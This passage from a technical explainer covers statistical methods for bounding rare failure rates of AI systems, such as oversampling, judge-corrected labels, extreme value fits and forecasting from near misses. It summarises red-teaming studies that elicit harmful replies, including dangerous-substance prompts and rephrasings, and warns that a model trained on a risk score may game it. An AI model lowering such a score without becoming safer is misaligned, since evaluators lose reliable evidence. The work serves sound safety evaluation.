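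Small benchmarks are much further from this standard. In the part of Broadwater's study that imitates ordinary benchmark practice, each model answers about 90 prompts three times at temperature zero, a setting that makes repeated answers nearly identical. If the 270 answers were independent and none failed, the bound would be 1.1%, or 11,000 failures per million uses. If the three answers to each prompt always passed or failed together, there would effectively be only 90 examples, and the bound would be 3.3%, or 33,000 per million. Both figures apply only to prompts like those in the benchmark.

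A clean test also offers little assurance about the uses that immediately follow it. After 1,000 clean examples, the evaluator cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate of about 0.3%, which would give an even chance of at least one failure in the next 232 uses. This number of uses grows in proportion to the size of the test, so after 10,000 clean examples the evaluator still cannot rule out, at the same confidence, an even chance of a failure within about 2,300 uses.

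A failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses would not appear in about 90% of tests with 10,000 examples, the largest size in the table. A system used a million times a day would still produce about ten such failures daily.

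## Ways to reach further into the tail and what each assumes

An evaluator with too few calibration examples for the target tail level has to add other information, because those examples alone can't distinguish a safe system from a dangerous one. This information might be about where failures occur, how a cheap automatic judge grades the outputs, or what shape the tail has. Each kind can let a small sample support a claim further into the tail, but if the information is wrong, the claim may be wrong too.

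### Oversampling risky cases

Suppose the chatbot company wants to certify that fewer than 0.1% of replies fail. With random sampling, this takes 2,995 clean replies. The company believes that nearly all failures occur in the 5% of conversations that mention weapons or self-harm, which a keyword filter can pick out. If failures occur only there, a failure rate below 2% in that group keeps the overall rate below 0.1%. Showing this takes 149 clean replies from that group.

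Those 149 replies reveal nothing about the other 95% of conversations. If 0.2% of replies there fail, the overall rate is at least 0.19%, nearly twice the certified limit. The company has to bound both terms of this sum:

overall failure rate = 0.05 × (rate in the risky group) + 0.95 × (rate in the rest)

Keeping the second term alone below 0.1% takes 2,845 clean replies from the rest. Adding the 149 risky ones gives 2,994, almost exactly as many as random sampling needs. When no reply fails, oversampling doesn't meaningfully reduce the number of replies needed unless the company has other evidence about the rest.

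If the failure is an unauthorized refund, and the software lets the chatbot issue refunds only in the risky conversations, the failure rate in other conversations is zero by design. If earlier audits instead limit that rate to 0.05%, the company needs 284 clean replies from the risky group. It should still spot-check the other conversations, although a small check can easily miss a problem. If their failure rate were 0.2%, a sample of 300 replies would contain no failures 55% of the time.

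Oversampling can also improve an estimate while loosening the bound. Suppose 2% of replies in the risky group fail and none fail elsewhere, for an overall rate of 0.1%. A random sample of 1,000 contains one failure on average, so the typical error is as large as the rate. A sample of 500 from each group contains about ten failures, which cuts the typical error to a third of the rate. But with delta split equally between the groups, the 95% upper bound is 0.88%, compared with 0.47% for one failure in 1,000 random replies. Most of the 0.88% comes from the other group, because 500 replies without a failure are only weak evidence that its failure rate is low.

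Importance sampling extends this idea by giving every case its own known probability of selection. As with a changed mix of cases, the evaluator weights each loss. The weight is the case's probability in deployment divided by its probability of selection.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, oversample harmful outputs instead of risky inputs. To estimate how often a model answers a given prompt harmfully, they sample from a copy of the model whose internal activations they have shifted towards harmful replies. They then reweight the results, so that a harmful reply the copy is 100 times as likely to write as the original counts as a hundredth of a reply. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

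Ordinary evaluations miss most of this risk because they sample only one reply per prompt. Angell and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful prompts. The model's single most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the prompts, but when they drew 10,000 replies per prompt, 74% of the prompts produced at least one harmful reply.

The method assumes that the altered copy can produce every harmful reply the original can, and does so often enough. Angell and colleagues ensure that it can by mixing some of the original model's probabilities into the copy. But if the copy rarely writes one kind of harmful reply, most samples will miss it and the estimate will be too low. An estimate that depends on a few very heavily weighted replies is a warning sign. Comparison with ordinary sampling is a better check, but 10,000 ordinary samples can't verify probabilities far below one in 10,000. The method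 also requires access to the model's weights and relies on an automatic judge.

Each estimate applies to only one prompt. Angell and colleagues estimated the probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful reply to a prompt about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. The estimate rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 when they had another model rephrase the prompt.

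Some methods need only a model's replies. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often models produce extremely long replies, using as few as 200 evaluations. The method draws a set of prompts, keeps those with the most extreme replies, generates variations whose replies are at least as extreme, and repeats. If each round keeps the most extreme tenth, three rounds reach events with a probability of one in 1,000. However, the method builds its prompts from random points in another model's token space, and the paper warns that the probabilities are not estimates for real use. The results also varied substantially with the model that supplied the token space.

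### Cheap labels corrected by a few true ones

An automatic judge can grade 50,000 replies for less than experts charge for 1,000. Prediction-powered inference combines the two sets of grades:

failure rate = (judge's failure rate on the large set) + (average of true loss minus judge's loss on the expert-graded set)

The second term corrects the judge's bias. Because the large set contributes little sampling error, most of the uncertainty comes from the correction, which varies little if the judge and the experts usually agree.

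In *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024) use this idea to tune AI systems with a high-confidence guarantee. For pass/fail losses, they compute one Clopper–Pearson bound on the share of outputs the judge fails and another on the share the judge passes but an expert would fail. Their sum is a valid bound on the true failure rate, however bad the judge is.

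Suppose 5% of replies fail, and the judge catches nine in ten of these failures without false alarms. If experts grade 1,000 replies and find 50 failures, the ordinary 95% bound is 6.3%. The judge marks 4.5% of the 50,000 other replies as failures, which bounds the share it flags at 4.7%. The experts find five failures in their 1,000 that the judge missed, which bounds the missed share at 1.1%. Adding the two gives a combined bound of 5.8%, which is 0.8 points above the true rate instead of 1.3.

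Now suppose the experts find no failures. Their grades alone bound the failure rate at 0.30%. The combined method also needs a bound on the failures the judge misses, and 1,000 expert grades can't push that below about 0.30% either. With a tenth of delta reserved for the rate of failures the judge reports, the bound on missed failures is 0.31%, and the company must add the bound on reported failures to it. The combined bound is therefore higher than the ordinary one, even with a perfect judge. Without an assumption about the judge's accuracy, the number of true labels limits how low a failure rate the company can certify, however many replies the judge grades.

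Einbinder and colleagues tested the method at much looser limits. On ImageNet photographs, they allowed a 15% error rate with 90% confidence and used a classifier with about 81% accuracy to supply the missing labels. With small labelled sets, the pass/fail version gave less cautious and more consistent results than labelled data alone. With 130 labelled images, a version based on a normal approximation exceeded the error limit in 18% of trials, rather than the permitted 10%. Treating the classifier's labels as true also broke the guarantee. On film reviews, the pass/fail version helped with 300 labelled reviews but lost its advantage with 4,000.

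The method assumes that both sets come from the same distribution, which the company can check by comparing the judge's results on them. If the judge fails 2% of replies in the large set and 6% in the expert-graded set, something is wrong with the sampling.

### Synthetic examples and substitute distributions

A model can also generate whole calibration examples. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2025) limits the damage that bad synthetic data can do. Under its rule, a system passes if the real data alone pass the test at the usual delta, or if the real and synthetic data together pass at that delta and the real data alone pass at a slightly looser one. The chance of a false pass never exceeds the looser delta, whatever the synthetic data look like.

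This safeguard also limits how many real examples synthetic data can save. To certify a failure rate below 1% at a delta of 5%, the company needs 299 clean real examples. If it accepts a looser delta of 7%, it still needs 265, so even perfect synthetic data save only 34. It could save the same 34 without synthetic data by choosing a delta of 7%. Good synthetic data only bring the actual error closer to 5%.

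In one of the paper's examples, the procedure decides which parts of a protein structure predicted by AlphaFold are reliable enough to use. With a 5% error limit and real data alone, it rejected the entire structure. With synthetic data and a looser limit of 10%, it rejected 85.6% of the structure, and the error was about 7%.

For guarantees that hold only on average, *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Lotan and colleagues, 2025) matches each real calibration score to a synthetic score of similar rank. The worst-case coverage depends only on the sample sizes and the method's settings. The paper's formula implies that with 15 real examples, a bound that is always finite can guarantee at most 15/16 coverage, or about 94%, if the synthetic data are misleading. *How Synthetic Labels Improve Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses synthetic labels to learn how uncertainty varies between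 inputs, but keeps a separate set of trusted labels for the final calibration.

The same difficulty arises when an evaluator bounds CVaR using a substitute distribution, such as a judge's scores. Let e be the most by which the share of judge scores at or below any value can exceed the share of true losses at or below it. If e is smaller than tau, *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* proves that

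true CVaR ≤ (e/tau) × B + (1 - e/tau) × (average of the judge's scores over their worst tau - e)

Suppose e is 0.1% and the worst 0.9% of the judge's scores average 0.30. With a maximum loss of 1, the true 99% CVaR is at most 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.37. That is a strong bound if e is 0.1%, but verifying that e is this small by comparing the two distributions with the DKW inequality would take about 1.5 million expert grades.

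Grading the same replies twice takes much less grading, because e cannot exceed the share of replies whose true loss is above the judge's score. If none of 1,000 replies has a true loss above its score, e is at most 0.30% with 95% confidence. The first term of the bound is then 0.30B, the same as the floor for 1,000 perfect replies without a judge. To get below that floor, the evaluator must assume that the judge is more accurate than can be proved from the expert grades.

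### Extrapolating the shape of the tail

Extreme value theory replaces missing observations with an assumption about shape. Above a high enough threshold, the tails of many distributions are close to a generalized Pareto distribution, which has a scale, sigma, and a shape, xi. A positive xi means a heavy tail, zero means an exponential one, and a negative xi means that losses have an upper limit. The evaluator chooses a threshold u, fits the two numbers to the losses above it, and calculates

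quantile = u + (sigma/xi) × ( (s/tau)^xi - 1 )

where s is the share of losses above u. When xi is zero, the formula becomes u + sigma × ln(s/tau).

The team that wanted to certify the 99.9% quantile for a hospital had 2,000 graded letters, which is too few for a distribution-free bound. Suppose 5% of the letters score above 0.20 and the fitted scale parameter is 0.10. The table gives the extrapolated quantiles for three values of the shape parameter.

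| Shape (xi) | 99.9% quantile | 99.99% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| -0.2 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 0.2 | 0.79 | 1.43 |

With 100 letters above the threshold, the standard error of xi is about 0.10, so the data could hardly distinguish these shapes. The last figure is also impossible, because the maximum score is 1.

*Extreme Conformal Prediction* allows for this uncertainty by using the upper end of a confidence interval for the extrapolated quantile. To cover 99.9% of future cases on average, it can use the upper end of a 99.95% interval for the 99.95% quantile, since the two errors of 0.05% add up to the permitted 0.1%. The guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, and only if the confidence interval is correct.

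The paper tested the method in simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 calibration examples and tail masses from 0.1% down to 0.001%. Ordinary conformal prediction needs 99,999 examples for a tail mass of 0.001%, so the simulations went up to 100 times further into the tail than it could with the same data. Using the fitted quantile without a margin often covered too few cases. The most cautious type of interval, based on profile likelihood, covered enough cases on average in nearly every scenario. It fell slightly short with 10,000 examples and a tail mass of 0.001% when the underlying predictions came from a neural network. At that tail mass, the calculation failed to produce an interval in up to 85% of runs with 1,000 examples, at most 2% with about 3,200, and none with 10,000.

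The paper also forecast the daily flow of the Aare, a river that has flooded Bern several times, using ten years of data for calibration and 38 years for testing. At the 99.99% level, ordinary conformal prediction gave infinite bounds. The new method gave finite bounds, and the flow exceeded them no more often than that level allows. This is weak evidence, because only 1.4 exceedances would be expected in 38 years. If exceedances were independent and twice as frequent as allowed, there would still be a 23% chance of seeing one or none. The analysis left out the years after 1999 because the distribution of the river's flow had changed, and a tail fitted to past data can't account for such a change.

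For an AI system, a more likely problem is a rare kind of failure unrelated to the ordinary bad outputs. Suppose 0.12% of the hospital letters contain a dangerous dose and score 1. The true 99.9% quantile is 1, but 9% of samples of 2,000 contain no such letter, and a curve fitted to one of those samples could estimate the quantile at about 0.6.

The team can partly check the tail's shape by refitting the curve with several thresholds. If the extrapolated quantile changes a lot, the tail does not yet follow a Pareto shape at those thresholds. Stable results support the fit within the observed range but can't rule out a separate kind of failure beyond it. The method also needs graded losses with few ties, since pass/fail losses have no tail shape to fit.

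### Forecasting rare behaviors from near misses

Jones and colleagues extrapolate from each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a response sampled from the model shows the unwanted behavior. A prompt that draws a harmful reply once in 1,000 attempts will usually look safe in a test, but its elicitation probability still helps estimate the tail.

The method has three steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p for each test prompt and convert it to a score, -ln(-ln p).
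2. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line and extend it to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

Suppose that among 1,000 prompts, the highest elicitation probability is 1% and the tenth-highest is 0.1%. If both lie on the fitted line, -ln p falls by a third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The line then predicts a highest probability of about 5% among 10,000 prompts and 13% among 100,000.

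Jones and colleagues tested this on prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes and models, 72% were that close, and 34% of forecasts were too low. An alternative method, which fitted a normal curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. The largest deployments they forecast were about 1,000 times the size of the test, so a forecast for billions of prompts would go well beyond what they checked.

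Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. Measuring the probability of any harmful answer requires repeated sampling, so forecasting saves prompts but needs many more outputs for each one. In a smaller experiment that used repeated sampling, the forecasts were right in three quarters of cases about whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

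Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the computation this step needs. They used estimates from 30% of a set of 7,725 rephrased prompts to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. This was an easier test than Jones and colleagues' because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first. The split was also random, so both groups probably contained versions of the same prompts.

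The forecast has been less accurate on real prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to toxic prompts from real conversations and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they extrapolated from 250 prompts to 2,050 and got a forecast that was too low by a factor of about 60.

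They trace such errors to two assumptions. The first is that the line stays straight, which fails for many common distributions. If the tail is heavier than exponential on the score's scale, the forecast tends to be too low. The second is that the test set contains the kinds of prompts that will be riskiest in deployment. In one of their experiments, only 0.32% of prompts were optimized attacks, so about 87% of test sets of 44 prompts would contain none, while 94% of deployments of 891 prompts would contain at least one.

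An evaluator can look for curvature by fitting the line to a random tenth of the test prompts and comparing its forecast with the results on the rest. This check can't reveal a kind of prompt missing from the test set.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model so that its worst cases are easier to forecast. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, fine-tuning reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks less likely. On the real toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced the error by a factor of 3.2. They warn that a model trained on a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, so evaluators should also use measurements that were not used in training.

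### Choosing between them

| Method | What it assumes | Gain | How a failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversampling risky cases | Other evidence limits failures among the rest | 149 clean examples instead of 2,995 if the rest never fails | Failures in random checks of the rest |
| Cheap labels with corrections | The large set and the expert-graded set come from the same distribution | Slack of 0.8 points instead of 1.3 at a 5% failure rate, but none after a clean sheet | The judge gives different results on the two sets |
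| Extreme value extrapolation | The tail keeps its fitted shape | Tail masses up to 100 times smaller in simulations | Estimates change with the threshold, or later losses exceed the bound too often |
| Forecasting from near misses | The line stays straight and the test includes the riskiest kinds of prompts | Within a factor of ten in 86% of forecasts for 100 times as many prompts | Forecasts from part of the test set miss the rest, or a new kind of prompt scores far above the line |

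Only corrected cheap labels keep a guarantee close to the distribution-free one, and they help least with failures too rare to appear in the labelled set. Oversampling is worthwhile when the company has strong reason to believe that the cases outside the oversampled group are safe, especially if the system's design enforces this. The two extrapolation methods reach furthest into the tail, but the test data can't rule out the extrapolation errors that matter most.

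Extrapolation is therefore more useful for planning than for certification. If near misses suggest that a deployment will probably produce a serious failure, the company can fix the problem or collect more data without waiting for proof. If the forecast is reassuring, the company should report it separately from any certified bound. The hospital team's distribution-free bound on the 99.85% quantile was 0.82, while the estimate of the 99.9% quantile from the exponential curve is 0.59. A reader who saw only these two numbers might take the extrapolated figure for the better guarantee, because it is lower even though it concerns a more extreme quantile.
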